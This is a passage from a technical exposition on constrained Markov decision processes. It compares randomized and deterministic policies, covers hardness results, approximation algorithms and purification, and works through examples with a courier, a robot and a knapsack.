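where the denominator is the total share of state $y$ under $\sigma[y,a]$. Denardo and colleagues give this formula. It has to hold because $\sigma[y,a]$ is the only policy in the mixture that ever takes $a$ in $y$, so it must supply the whole share of that pair by itself.

When the van starts ready and the toll budget is 20, the courier takes the motorway with probability 10/13 on every ready morning. The motorway's share is 2/3, and ready mornings have a share of 5/6 if she always takes the motorway. The formula therefore gives the motorway a weight of $\tfrac23 \big/ \tfrac56 = \tfrac45$, the same probability found by setting the expected tolls to 20. The back road's weight is $\tfrac15 \big/ 1 = \tfrac15$.

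If a policy randomizes in several states, the agent can split off one deterministic policy at a time. Suppose a robot is equally likely to start each run on the ground floor or the upper floor, and stays on that floor. Each floor has its own noise budget, and the best stationary policy hurries with probability 0.7 on the ground floor and 0.4 on the upper floor.

- Start with the policy "hurry on both floors". Its weight can be at most 0.4, because that uses up all the hurrying on the upper floor.
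- Change only the upper floor, which gives "hurry only on the ground floor". The remaining ground-floor hurrying allows a weight of 0.3.
- Change the ground floor too. "Never hurry" gets the remaining 0.3.

The mixture has three policies for two budgets, and each policy differs from the previous one on only one floor. Feinberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes*, give an efficient algorithm that produces such a chain for any policy in a finite discounted problem. They compute optimal mixtures by solving for a stationary policy and then splitting it with this algorithm. The split needn't be unique. Denardo and colleagues describe a policy that tosses a fair coin in each of two unconnected states. It can be split into two policies that each take the same action in both states, or into two that each take opposite actions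 in the two states.

### Equal averages, different runs

Splitting preserves the occupancy measure, and therefore every expected reward and cost, but it can change what happens in a particular run. Suppose an agent chooses between Fast and Slow ten times, without discounting, and has a total budget of 3. It can choose Fast with probability 0.3 in each round, or it can draw once at the start and use Fast in all ten rounds with probability 0.3 and Slow in all ten otherwise.

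| | A fresh draw every round | One draw at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 58 | 58 |
| Expected cost | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of the cost | 1.45 | 4.58 |
| Probability of a cost above 3 | 35% | 30% |
| Average overrun in those runs | 1.6 | 7 |
| Probability of a cost of 10 | 6 in a million | 30% |

With fresh draws, a Fast round often offsets a Slow one, so the cost stays fairly close to 3. With a single draw, every round is the same, so the cost is either 0 or 10. The gap widens in longer runs, because the standard deviation of the cost grows with the square root of the number of rounds under fresh draws, but in proportion to the number of rounds under a single draw. Over 1,000 rounds with a budget of 300, the standard deviation is about 14 with fresh draws and 458 with a single draw.

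Drawing once for the whole run breaks the budget slightly less often than drawing every round, but by much more when it does. The two policies are equally good in a CMDP, and an almost-sure constraint would rule out both. An agent that can count rounds could instead choose Fast in exactly three of them, without drawing at all. If the rounds were ten people waiting for treatment, they would clearly care whether they shared one draw or each had their own.

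The single draw in the table has more variable costs because it allows only two schedules of Fast and Slow rounds, not because it happens before the first round. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible schedules. If the agent drew one of them at the start, giving each the probability it has under fresh draws, its runs would have exactly the same distribution as if it had drawn every round. By Kuhn's theorem, any randomized policy has an equivalent that draws a deterministic policy at the start, but the agent may have to draw from an enormous set, even though a few deterministic policies are enough to match the averages. If the rounds never end, every infinite sequence of heads and tails is a different schedule. Main and Randour point out that reproducing a coin toss in every round then takes uncountably many deterministic policies, infinitely many of which need unlimited memory.

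### Policies that stop randomizing

An agent can also randomize a few times early on and then follow a deterministic policy, without committing to one plan for the whole run. If the ten-round budget were 3.5, the agent could choose Fast in the first three rounds, toss a fair coin to choose between Fast and Slow in the fourth, and choose Slow from then on. Its cost would be 3 or 4, and its expected reward would be 61, the highest the budget allows.

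The courier can do something similar. Suppose her toll budget is 22 and the van is ready on the first morning. She tosses a biased coin that morning only, taking the motorway with probability 0.4 and the back road otherwise, and takes the motorway on every ready morning after that. Her expected tolls are $0.4 \times 25 + 0.6 \times 20 = 22$, and her expected reward is 48.8, the highest possible within the budget. She can get the same expected reward with a stationary policy, but she then has to toss a coin on every ready morning, taking the motorway with probability 55/64. With a budget of 10, she can take the back road for the first four mornings, take the motorway on the fifth with probability 0.88, and take it on every ready morning after that.

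This is possible in general for discounted problems. Feinberg and Shwartz first proved it in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995), where the reward and the costs can be sums of parts with different discount factors, as in production problems with several time scales. If some policy meets the budgets, then some optimal policy is deterministic and stationary from some step onwards. Before that step it may depend on the date and randomize, but over all dates and states it uses at most $K$ actions beyond the one per state and date that a deterministic policy uses. So no run needs more than $K$ random choices, whereas a stationary policy may have to make infinitely many.

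For a single discount factor, Feinberg and Shwartz's 1996 paper also shows that changes in such a policy over time add at most $K$ actions, too. The paper includes an algorithm for finding these policies. *Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies* (2010) improves the algorithm by tracking how the optimal stationary policy changes as the budgets change.

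## How much can deterministic policies lose?

An agent that isn't allowed to randomize may lose nothing or nearly everything at stake. In Szepesvári's example with the states L and R, the best deterministic policy earns half as much as the best randomized one whenever the probability $\beta$ of starting in L is strictly between 0.5 and 1. The loss is $1-\beta$.

We can judge the size of this loss by comparing it with the gap between the best and worst policies when there is no constraint. Always moving from L earns 1 and always staying earns $1-\beta$, so the gap is $\beta$. When $\beta$ is 0.9, the deterministic agent loses 0.1 out of a gap of 0.9. When $\beta$ is 0.51, the randomized policy earns 0.98 and the deterministic one 0.49, so the loss is 0.49 out of a gap of 0.51. As $\beta$ falls towards one half, the loss approaches the whole gap, which is the worst case that *Constrained MDPs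 and the reward hypothesis* describes, but at exactly one half there is no loss. A tiny change in the starting odds can take a deterministic agent from no loss to almost the largest possible one, while the best randomized policy's reward barely changes.

The ratio between the rewards of the best randomized and best deterministic policies can be arbitrarily large. In the choice between Fast and Slow with a budget of 0.3, if Slow earned only 0.01 instead of 4, the randomized policy would earn $0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 0.01 = 3.007$, about 300 times as much as always choosing Slow. The ratio grows without limit as Slow's reward shrinks to zero. But ratios are an unreliable measure of the loss, because they change when the same amount is added to both rewards. If both actions earned 100 more, the agent would face the same decision and lose the same 2.997, but the ratio would be only 1.03.

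### A bound for one budget

With a single budget, the loss has a simple upper bound. It rests on the fact that any randomized policy has the same expected totals as a mixture of deterministic ones, which *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) also uses. An optimal policy for one budget needs at most two of them. Suppose the budget binds and the optimum mixes a policy within the budget, with reward $v_1$ and cost $C_1$, and a policy over the budget, with reward $v_2$ and cost $C_2$. If the second has weight $w$, the optimal reward is

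$$(1-w)\,v_1 + w\,v_2 = v_1 + w\,(v_2 - v_1).$$

A deterministic agent can always follow the policy within the budget and earn $v_1$. So it loses at most $w(v_2 - v_1)$.

The weight follows from the budget. The mixture spends exactly $B$, so $(1-w)C_1 + wC_2 = B$, which gives $w = (B-C_1)/(C_2-C_1)$ and

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; (B - C_1) \times \frac{v_2 - v_1}{C_2 - C_1}.$$

The first factor is the part of the budget that the lower-cost policy leaves unused, and the fraction is the extra reward per unit of extra cost. A deterministic agent therefore loses at most the extra reward that using the rest of the budget could have added.

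For Fast and Slow with the original rewards, the bound is $0.3 \times (10-4) = 1.8$, and the actual loss is $5.8 - 4 = 1.8$. The bound is also exact for the courier with a ready van and a toll budget of 20, if she must follow a stationary policy. Her optimal mixture gives the motorway a weight of 4/5, so the bound is $0.8 \times (50-40) = 8$. The mixture earns 48 and the back road earns 40, so her actual loss is also 8.

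The actual loss is smaller than the bound when some other deterministic policy makes better use of the budget. If the agent can choose Slow, Medium, or the extra action that earns 5 and uses the budget exactly, the best randomized policy earns 6.5 by mixing Slow and Medium. The bound on the loss is $0.5 \times (9-4) = 2.5$, but a deterministic policy that chooses the extra action loses only 1.5.

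The bound also suggests why losses might be small in large problems. Suppose a run starts in one of 100 rooms with equal probability, and the agent chooses Fast or Slow there once. The budget is 0.305. The agent can choose Fast in 30 rooms, toss a fair coin to decide in one more, and choose Slow in the rest, for an expected reward of 5.83. If it replaces the coin toss with Slow, it still earns 5.80. The loss is small because the two deterministic policies in the mixture differ in only one room, which the agent rarely sees. In the limit where no single state has positive probability, deterministic policies lose nothing. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) relies on this result. But having many states doesn't guarantee a small loss. If one room accounted for half of all starts, choosing Fast there could exceed the budget, and choosing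 Slow could give up a lot of reward.

### How memory reduces the loss

The bound holds even for stationary policies, and a deterministic agent with memory can often do better. For example, the courier loses nothing with a budget of 20, because she can take the back road on the first morning and the motorway from then on.

She can use a budget of 22 in full without randomizing. Taking the back road on the first morning would leave 2 unspent, and taking the motorway on every ready morning would cost 25. Instead, she takes the motorway on the first morning, the back road on the second if the van is ready, and the motorway on all later ready mornings. One morning on the back road saves 5 in expected tolls, counted from that morning. Here the saving comes a day later, which multiplies it by 0.8, and the van is ready on the second morning in only three runs out of four. The saving is therefore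 $5 \times 0.8 \times 0.75 = 3$, so her expected tolls are exactly 22. Her expected reward is 48.8, as high as with the best randomized policy.

An exact fit won't always be so easy to find. With a budget of 10, she could take the back road for five mornings and the motorway on every ready morning after that. This uses about 8.2 of the budget and earns about 43.28, while the best randomized policy earns 44. She loses 0.72, compared with 4 if she always takes the back road. Memory lets her put off the decision that doesn't fit the budget until discounting has made it less important. An agent with only one decision to make can't put it off, so the worst case is the same with memory as without.

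### No deterministic policy may be within several budgets

The bound assumes that one of the policies in the mixture is within the budget. With a single budget, this is true whenever any policy is within the budget, because some deterministic stationary policy has the lowest expected cost of any policy.

With two budgets, the policy that uses the least of one may exceed the other. For the lorry that has to spare two villages, either fixed route reaches twice the limit for one village. With $n$ villages and a limit of $1/n$ for each, any fixed route reaches $n$ times the limit for one of them. In these cases no deterministic policy meets all the limits, so there is no reward to compare with the optimum and the loss is undefined.

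Memory would help if a lorry came every day and the limits applied to long-run averages, because the driver could then alternate between the villages. With only one lorry, there is no earlier choice to remember, so memory doesn't help.

### Losses in test problems

Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and Cevik (2022), in *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes*, measured the loss from using deterministic policies in six standard test problems, after adding costs and budgets to them. In all six, the agent can't observe the state directly. In *tiger*, for example, the agent stands in front of two doors. Opening one earns 10, and opening the other, which has a tiger behind it, loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 and gives a fairly reliable hint about where the tiger is. Listening uses twice as much of the budget as opening a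 door. The other problems involve inspecting painted parts, choosing what to show visitors to an online shop, querying one of two servers, crossing a small maze, and looking for valuable rocks with a robot. The problems have between 2 and 129 states.

An agent that can't see the state has to act on its *belief*, the probability it assigns to each possible state. There are infinitely many beliefs, so Helmeczi and colleagues replaced them with a grid of 200 points, or 1,000 for the rock problem, and treated each point as a state. They solved the resulting approximate CMDP once as a linear program, which allows randomized policies, and once with extra variables that force the policy to be deterministic. They used 100 starting beliefs and three budgets for each problem. Some versions had a horizon of 5 or 20 steps, and others had an infinite horizon with a discount factor of 0.9.

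With a fixed horizon, deterministic policies lost very little in all six problems except the maze and the rock problem. With an infinite horizon, Helmeczi and colleagues found that a significant number of deterministic policies did substantially worse than the randomized ones. But for at least 80% of the starting beliefs in the rock problem, the deterministic policy's reward was within 1% of the randomized policy's.

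Much of this difference comes from memory. In the fixed-horizon versions, the policy could depend on the step, so the agent facing the tiger could listen at some steps and not at others. In the infinite-horizon versions, the policy was stationary and had to do the same thing whenever the agent had the same belief, so it could spread a limited amount of listening over time only by randomizing.

In the maze, by contrast, deterministic policies lost less in endless runs than in short ones. When the agent has only a few steps, a budget that keeps it out of one square may also keep it from reaching the goal. With unlimited time, it can take a detour for a small penalty. In the rock problem, more time didn't help much. Helmeczi and colleagues suggest that an agent whose budget doesn't allow it to check a rock may never learn whether to collect it, and most of the reward comes from collecting good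 rocks.

These results are better evidence about the approximate CMDPs than about the original problems. In the endless version of the rock problem with the smallest budget, the linear program gave an expected reward of 20.57, but the randomized policy earned only 3.09 when Helmeczi and colleagues simulated it. Comparing the best randomized and deterministic policies for an approximate CMDP is still legitimate, since it is itself a CMDP, but the comparison doesn't show how much a real robot would lose by using a deterministic policy.

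The losses are also hard to compare because they are percentages of the randomized policy's reward. In the endless version of *tiger*, that reward was about −292 with the smallest budget and 8.5 with the largest, from the standard starting belief. A loss of 5 would count as less than 2% with the smallest budget and 59% with the largest. Six small problems with budgets chosen by hand can't establish what is typical, but they do show that the worst case is far from inevitable, at least when a policy can depend on the time.

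### Why people want deterministic policies anyway

Randomness can be hard to defend even when it increases the expected reward. Szepesvári's post argues that if a die decides what each visitor to a website sees, people will ask who is accountable, whether anyone can reproduce the decision, and how to explain it. Engineers can reproduce every draw by recording the random number generator's seed, but that doesn't give a visitor a reason for what happened.

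McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Other drivers need to predict what the car will do, and robots working together need to predict each other. Helmeczi and colleagues point out that in medicine, choosing at random between treatment plans for identical patients is generally not allowed.

These reasons don't all favour the same kind of policy. A car that follows a deterministic policy with a long memory may look as erratic to other drivers as one that tosses a coin, because they don't know what is in its memory. A mixture policy draws its plan at random, but only once, so it is easy to predict after the plan is announced. A hospital that gives a scarce treatment to the first three of ten identical patients follows a deterministic rule but still treats identical patients differently.

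A deterministic stationary policy avoids most of these complaints, since anyone can predict its action from the state. But it is the most restrictive kind of policy, so it can lose the most reward. It also doesn't guarantee that every run stays within the budget, because the environment is still random.

### Why the best deterministic policy is hard to find

Solving the linear program and then always taking the most likely action in each state can produce a policy that exceeds the budget. For example, the courier with a budget of 20 should take the motorway with probability 10/13. Under this rule she would take it every ready morning, at a cost of 25.

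Some learning methods do something similar by training a randomized policy and switching off its randomness before deployment. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses this step under the assumption that rewards and costs change only gradually with the policy. A small amount of randomness is then safe to remove because it has little effect on either. The assumption doesn't hold for the choice between Fast and Slow or between the two villages, because there is no gradual change from one option to the other.

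Finding the best deterministic policy exactly is *NP-hard*. An algorithm that did this in polynomial time could also be used to solve many other problems in polynomial time, including familiar ones in packing, routing and scheduling. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, and nobody knows an algorithm that fast for any of these problems.

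One budget is enough to make the problem hard. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) proves a result of this kind using the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a knapsack can carry. The agent passes the items one at a time. If it takes an item, it receives the item's value as a reward and incurs its weight as a cost. If it skips the item, both are zero. The budget is the knapsack's capacity. Later values and weights are scaled up to cancel the discounting, so choosing a deterministic policy amounts to choosing a set of items.

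The paper states the result for a *chance constraint*, which limits the probability that the total cost exceeds the budget. But nothing in this example happens by chance, so a deterministic policy's expected cost is also its actual cost, and the same proof works for an ordinary CMDP. It also works for deterministic policies with memory, because the agent can have only one history at each item and remembering it adds nothing.

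A randomized policy is much easier to find. Suppose the capacity is 10 kg and there are three items.

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | 30 | 5 |
| B | 5 kg | 20 | 4 |
| C | 5 kg | 19 | 3.8 |

The agent can fill the knapsack in order of value per kilogram. It takes A, which leaves 4 kg, and then takes B with probability 4/5. The expected value is $30 + 0.8 \times 20 = 46$, the highest possible. (Four times out of five it carries 11 kg, so this only makes sense if the limit really is on the average.)

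Without randomizing, the agent can't take A together with either of the others. Its best choice is B and C, for a value of 39. This leaves out A, which the randomized policy always takes, so replacing the coin toss with a definite choice wouldn't have found this combination. Checking every combination is easy with three items, but each extra item doubles the number of combinations.

### Feinberg's reduction

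With two constraints, it can be NP-hard even to decide whether any deterministic stationary policy is feasible. Eugene Feinberg proved this in 2000, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains a proof that uses Hamiltonian cycles. A *Hamiltonian cycle* is a round trip through a network of one-way roads that visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether a network has one is a classic NP-hard problem.

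The proof turns the network into a constrained problem as follows.

1. Each of the $N$ towns becomes a state, and each road out of a town becomes an action that always leads to the town at the other end.
2. The agent starts in a chosen town $s_0$. A single quantity is 1 whenever the agent leaves $s_0$ and 0 otherwise.
3. A deterministic stationary policy picks one road out of each town. If the agent returns to $s_0$ after $m$ steps, it repeats the same trip forever, and the expected total of the quantity is $1 + \gamma^m + \gamma^{2m} + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma^m)$. If it never returns, the total is 1.
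4. The agent can't pass through any other town twice on the way back to $s_0$. It would take the same road out both times and go round in circles without ever returning. So a trip of $m$ steps visits $m$ different towns.
5. Two constraints require the total to be at least $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ and at most $1/(1-\gamma^N)$. Only a trip of exactly $N$ steps meets both, and such a trip visits every town once.

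A feasible deterministic stationary policy therefore exists exactly when the network has a Hamiltonian cycle. Any fast method for checking feasibility would also determine whether the network has such a cycle.

Randomized policies can meet the same two constraints without a Hamiltonian cycle. Suppose there are four towns and $\gamma = 1/2$, so the required total is 16/15. The only roads run from $s_0$ to $a$, from $a$ to $s_0$ and $b$, from $b$ to $c$, and from $c$ to $b$. No round trip visits all four towns, because no route leads from $b$ or $c$ back to $s_0$. Going back and forth between $s_0$ and $a$ gives a total of 4/3, and going on to $b$ gives 1. A mixture policy that draws the first option with probability 1/5 and the second with probability 4/5 gives $\tfrac15 \times \tfrac43 + \tfrac45 \times 1 = \tfrac{16}{15}$.

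This is why a linear program can check feasibility for randomized policies but not for deterministic ones. Randomized policies can achieve averages that fill the gaps between the possible round trips, while the hard question for deterministic policies is which round trips exist. The linear program requires all the constraints to have the same discount factor. Szepesvári cites another theorem of Feinberg's showing that checking feasibility is NP-hard for problems with $m$ states and $2m-1$ constraints, each with a different discount factor.

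The cycle proof applies only to stationary policies, because an agent with memory could leave the same town by different roads on different visits. It might then return to $s_0$ after exactly $N$ steps without having seen every town. Chang (2023), in *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality*, reports Feinberg's hardness result for stationary policies. For deterministic policies with memory, he describes earlier equations by Chen and Blankenship, and an algorithm by Chen and Feinberg that solves longer and longer finite problems. The algorithm's solutions approach an optimal policy, but each step has to consider every way of setting cost limits for the states, which Chang calls problematic to compute.

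### Searching with an integer program

An exact method for stationary policies is to add yes-or-no variables to the linear program. Dolgov and Durfee published such a *mixed-integer linear program* in 2005, and McMahan lists it among the methods that are exact but slow. The version that Helmeczi and colleagues use is easy to state in terms of the shares $\rho(s,a)$. For each state and action, add a variable $\theta(s,a)$ that can only be 0 or 1, and require

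$$\rho(s,a) \le \theta(s,a), \qquad \sum_a \theta(s,a) = 1 \quad \text{for every } s.$$

Exactly one action in each state can then have a positive share. For the courier, the linear program's solution gives the motorway a share of 2/3 and the back road 1/5, so both would need $\theta = 1$, which would violate the second condition. Setting $\theta = 1$ for the motorway gives tolls of 25, which exceeds the limit. The only remaining choice is the back road, which gives a reward of 40.

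With 20 states and two actions in each, there are about a million deterministic stationary policies, and with 40 states about a trillion. A solver can rule out many at once. It fixes a few of the yes-or-no variables and considers the best *randomized* policy for the rest. If that policy earns less than a deterministic policy the solver has already found, it can discard every deterministic policy with those fixed values. How well this works is hard to predict. Helmeczi and colleagues ran each of their six problems with 100 budgets, a horizon of 20 steps and a time limit of 1,000 seconds. The solver ran out of time for 23 of the budgets in *tiger*, which has only two underlying states, and for 13 in the rock problem. It finished every other run in time. The rock problem was one of the slowest to solve for deterministic policies, even though it was the fastest when randomized policies were allowed.

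Chang makes the problem easier by making the constraint stricter. He starts with a known deterministic policy and requires the new policy to have no higher expected cost from *every* state, not just on average from the start. One way to ensure this is to allow an action only if taking it once and then following the old policy has no higher expected cost than following the old policy throughout. Any combination of allowed actions is then feasible, and choosing the best one is an ordinary MDP. The result can be far from optimal. If the courier's old policy is to take the back road, which has zero cost, this rule never allows the motorway.

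### McMahan's approximation

McMahan's 2024 algorithm finds nearly optimal deterministic policies in polynomial time when there is only one constraint and the policies may use memory. An earlier method with a similar guarantee needed strong assumptions, such as a number of steps that stays fixed as the problem grows.

Suppose a run starts in one of two rooms with equal probability, and the agent chooses Fast or Slow. Fast has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, Slow has a reward of 4 and no cost, and the expected cost can be at most 0.5. The best deterministic policy chooses Fast in one room and Slow in the other, for an expected reward of 7. Backward induction can't find this policy by solving each room separately, because the rooms are identical.

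McMahan reverses the problem and looks for the lowest cost at which the agent can earn at least some amount $v$. To earn 7 on average, the agent can demand 10 from one room and 4 from the other, at an expected cost of 0.5. To earn more, it would have to demand more than 4 from each room and so choose Fast in both, which costs 1. So 7 is the most it can earn within the budget.

In a longer problem, the agent carries a demand along with the state. If it is in state $s$ and still has to earn $v$ on average, it chooses an action $a$ and a new demand $v_{s'}$ for each state it might reach next, such that

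$$r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{s'} \;\ge\; v.$$

Here the rewards are undiscounted. Once the demands are fixed, the agent can minimize the cost in each next state separately, so backward induction works again. It gives the lowest expected cost for each demand at the start. The answer is the largest demand whose cost is within the budget.

Doing this exactly could take far too long, because there may be an enormous number of possible demands, and even choosing how to divide one demand among the next states is as hard as the knapsack problem. McMahan's algorithm handles the next states one at a time and keeps a running total of the demand covered so far. It rounds both this total and the demands, so it only has to consider a manageable number of values.

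Rounding the rewards makes the demands slightly easier to meet, so the agent may earn a little less than the optimum, but it never makes the policy exceed the budget. If costs were rounded instead, a small error could make a policy that exceeds the budget appear to stay within it.

If there are $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions, and no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size, the algorithm gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best deterministic policy in a time of order

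$$\frac{H^7\, S^5\, A\, r_{\max}^3}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

That is polynomial, but not necessarily fast. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by 128, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by 8. For ten steps, ten states, two actions, rewards of at most 1 and an error of 0.1, the bound is $2 \times 10^{15}$, before any constant factor. This is an upper bound, and McMahan describes a way to reduce the running time by rounding differences instead of sums. Still, the result mainly shows that the time needn't grow exponentially. An integer program may well be quicker on a small problem.

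The guarantee also requires some limit on the rewards. If rewards can be extremely large compared with the size of the problem, guaranteeing a fixed error $\varepsilon$ is computationally hard, because the knapsack problem is a special case. For non-negative rewards, McMahan's second version guarantees a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the optimum, and its running time depends only on the logarithm of the rewards' range.

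The algorithm can handle only one constraint at a time, which may be a limit on the expected cost, an almost-sure constraint or an anytime constraint. With two, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a good approximation unless P = NP. The same is true with a single chance constraint. McMahan leaves open whether special cases with several constraints are easier.

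Because the agent carries its demand with it, it may act differently in the same state at the same step, depending on how it got there. The algorithm therefore doesn't solve Feinberg's problem for stationary policies. A hospital that used it wouldn't choose treatments at random, but two patients in the same condition could still get different treatments because of their histories.

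## When is randomization unnecessary?

An agent randomizes in a CMDP because it can't choose a fraction of an action. It doesn't need to randomize if it can spread the choice over several rounds, use chance events in its environment in place of its own random draw, or divide the action. Randomizing also stops helping if the limit applies to every run instead of the average across runs. Some of these alternatives require memory or precise observation, and some lower the reward the agent can get.

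### Taking turns

In ten rounds of Fast or Slow with a total budget of 3, an agent that counts rounds can choose Fast in the first three and Slow in the other seven. It earns $3 \times 10 + 7 \times 4 = 58$, as much as the best randomized policy, and every run costs exactly 3.

With a budget of 3.5, the best fixed schedule leaves half a unit unused and earns 3 less than the policy that tosses a coin in the fourth round. But the unused budget is always less than what one Fast round uses, so it matters less in longer runs. Over 1,000 rounds with a budget of 300.5, the best fixed schedule earns 5,800 and the best randomized policy earns 5,803.

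If the budget limits the long-run average cost per round, even this small loss disappears. To average 0.35, the agent can choose Fast in seven of every 20 rounds.

The same method works when the state changes. Suppose the courier's tolls may average at most 3 a day in the long run, with no discounting. The best stationary policy takes the motorway with probability 4/7 on every ready morning. She can do equally well by taking the motorway on four ready mornings and the back road on the next three, then repeating the cycle. The four motorway trips cause one breakdown on average, so the average cycle lasts eight days. She pays 24 in tolls per cycle, an average of 3 a day, and her reward averages $(4 \times 12 + 3 \times 8)/8 = 9$ a day.

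This is a round-robin policy. Ross, in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, proved that a policy of this type is optimal when there is a single budget on a long-run average, under the same assumption as his bound on randomization. He conjectured that a *steering policy*, which depends on the whole history but needs hardly more storage than a deterministic stationary policy, is also optimal. For example, the courier could take the motorway whenever her average toll so far is at most 3, and the back road otherwise. She only has to remember the date and her total tolls. This works for her because always taking the motorway costs 4.8 a day on average and the back road is free, so each choice moves the average back towards 3.

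With discounting, an early Fast round uses more of the budget than a late one, which can make it easier to use up the budget exactly. Suppose the agent chooses between Fast and Slow forever and picks Fast whenever its discounted cost fits within the remaining budget. If $\gamma$ is at least 1/2, this rule uses up any budget between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, the cost of always choosing Fast. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and a budget of 1.5, the agent chooses Fast in rounds 1, 5 and 12, which together cost about 1.496, and much later Fast rounds use up the rest.

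The rule works because a patient agent, with $\gamma \ge 1/2$, can always use up the remaining budget in later rounds. It skips round $t$ only if less than $\gamma^t$ is left, and the later rounds together can cost up to $\gamma^{t+1}/(1-\gamma)$, which is at least $\gamma^t$. A less patient agent may not be able to use the whole budget. If $\gamma$ is 0.4 and the budget is 0.8, choosing Fast in the first round costs 1, which is over budget, and choosing it in every later round costs only 0.67 in total.

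The courier can use the same idea. With a discounted budget of 10, she lost 0.72 by taking the back road for five mornings and the motorway from then on. She can avoid this loss by taking the back road for four mornings, the motorway on the next eight ready mornings, the back road on the one after that, and the back road again on later mornings set by a fixed schedule. Her expected tolls are then exactly 10 and her expected reward is 44, the same as with the best randomized policy. But she has to track her remaining budget exactly, and the schedule may never repeat.

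Economists have found a similar substitution in tax policy. *Optimal Random Taxation* (Shen and Kübler, 2026) studies a government that funds its spending by borrowing and by taxing work. The government can sometimes raise welfare by announcing a lottery over future taxes, because a small chance of a very high tax makes households save more, which makes borrowing cheaper. With complete financial markets, the government's budget constraints combine into one that must hold in expectation. A fixed tax plan then gives the same welfare as the lottery if households are patient enough and the limits on debt aren't too tight. The government commits to a high tax at a particular later date, or if a particular event happens, instead of creating a small chance of one in the next period.

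### Using chance in the world

An agent with only one decision can't alternate between actions, but it may be able to base its choice on an unpredictable observation. Suppose the agent has a budget of 0.3 and chooses once between Fast and Slow. Before choosing, it reads a sensor that is equally likely to show any number $u$ between 0 and 1. The reading affects neither reward nor cost. The agent can choose Fast whenever $u$ is below 0.3 and Slow otherwise. This policy is deterministic because the reading is part of the state. It earns 5.8 on average, as much as the best randomized policy.

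Matching several expected quantities at once requires choosing the readings more carefully. Suppose Fast also makes $2u$ units of noise. An agent that ignores the reading and chooses Fast with probability 0.3 has an expected cost of 0.3 and an expected noise of 0.3. Choosing Fast when $u$ is below 0.3 gives the same expected cost but an expected noise of 0.09. If the agent instead chooses Fast when $u$ is between 0.35 and 0.65, the expected cost and noise are both 0.3.

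A theorem by Lyapunov guarantees that a suitable set of readings exists for any finite number of quantities, provided no single reading has positive probability. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz used it around 1950 to eliminate randomization from certain one-step decisions in statistics.

*Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) proves the corresponding result for many steps. An MDP is *atomless* if the starting distribution and all the transition probabilities give each individual state probability zero. In an atomless discounted MDP with bounded rewards and costs, every policy has a deterministic stationary counterpart with the same expected reward and costs. Replacing a randomized policy with such a counterpart is called *purification*.

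Applying Lyapunov's theorem at each step isn't enough, because changing the action in some states changes how often the agent reaches others. Feinberg and Piunovskiy had already shown that deterministic policies suffice if they can depend on the time step, and found the result much harder to prove for stationary policies, which can't. Their proof for the stationary case shows that a continuous path connects the occupancy measures of any two deterministic stationary policies, and that every point on the path is the occupancy measure of a deterministic stationary policy. If there is only one total to match, these policies can therefore achieve every value between any two that they achieve. Induction extends this to several totals. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so no such path connects two policies with different occupancy measures.

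Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, give two new proofs of the theorem, which also cover more general state spaces. One proof considers the set of all occupancy measures that give a fixed set of expected totals, and shows that in an atomless problem its corners are exactly the measures of deterministic stationary policies. This is not true of the new corners that a budget creates in a finite problem. They also show that, without the atomless assumption, a stationary policy can match any $d$ expected totals by randomizing between the actions of at most $d+1$ deterministic policies.

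*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* applies purification to problems that have an optimal stationary policy but may have unbounded rewards. Its two models of a natural resource illustrate how random transitions can make randomized policies unnecessary. In both, someone consumes part of a stock $s$ in each period, and the authorities set a lower limit on a discounted total that depends on the stock. In the first model, consuming $a$ leaves a stock of exactly $\sqrt{s-a}$ for the next period. Because the next state is certain, the problem isn't atomless, and the theory only guarantees an optimal policy that randomizes between at most two amounts at each stock level. The second model has a different growth rule and adds a random shock in which no single value has positive probability. If no single starting stock has positive probability either, some deterministic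 stationary policy is optimal.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. In an example by Feinberg and Piunovskiy, the agent chooses any number strictly between 0 and 1 and earns that number. Deterministic policies can match every randomized one, but no policy is optimal, because every policy earns less than 1 and another policy always earns more.

The agent also has to observe the state precisely. If the sensor shows only 20 equally likely values, the agent can choose Fast for six of them and use a budget of 0.3 exactly. With a budget of 0.33, it could still choose Fast for only six, and would earn 5.8 instead of a randomized policy's 5.98. A finer sensor makes the loss smaller. Someone who can't see the sensor can't distinguish the six-value policy from one that chooses Fast at random with probability 0.3.

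### Limits on every run

An agent that must keep every run within the budget gains nothing from randomizing. If it chooses randomly between two actions, both must be safe because either could be chosen, so it can always take the better one instead.

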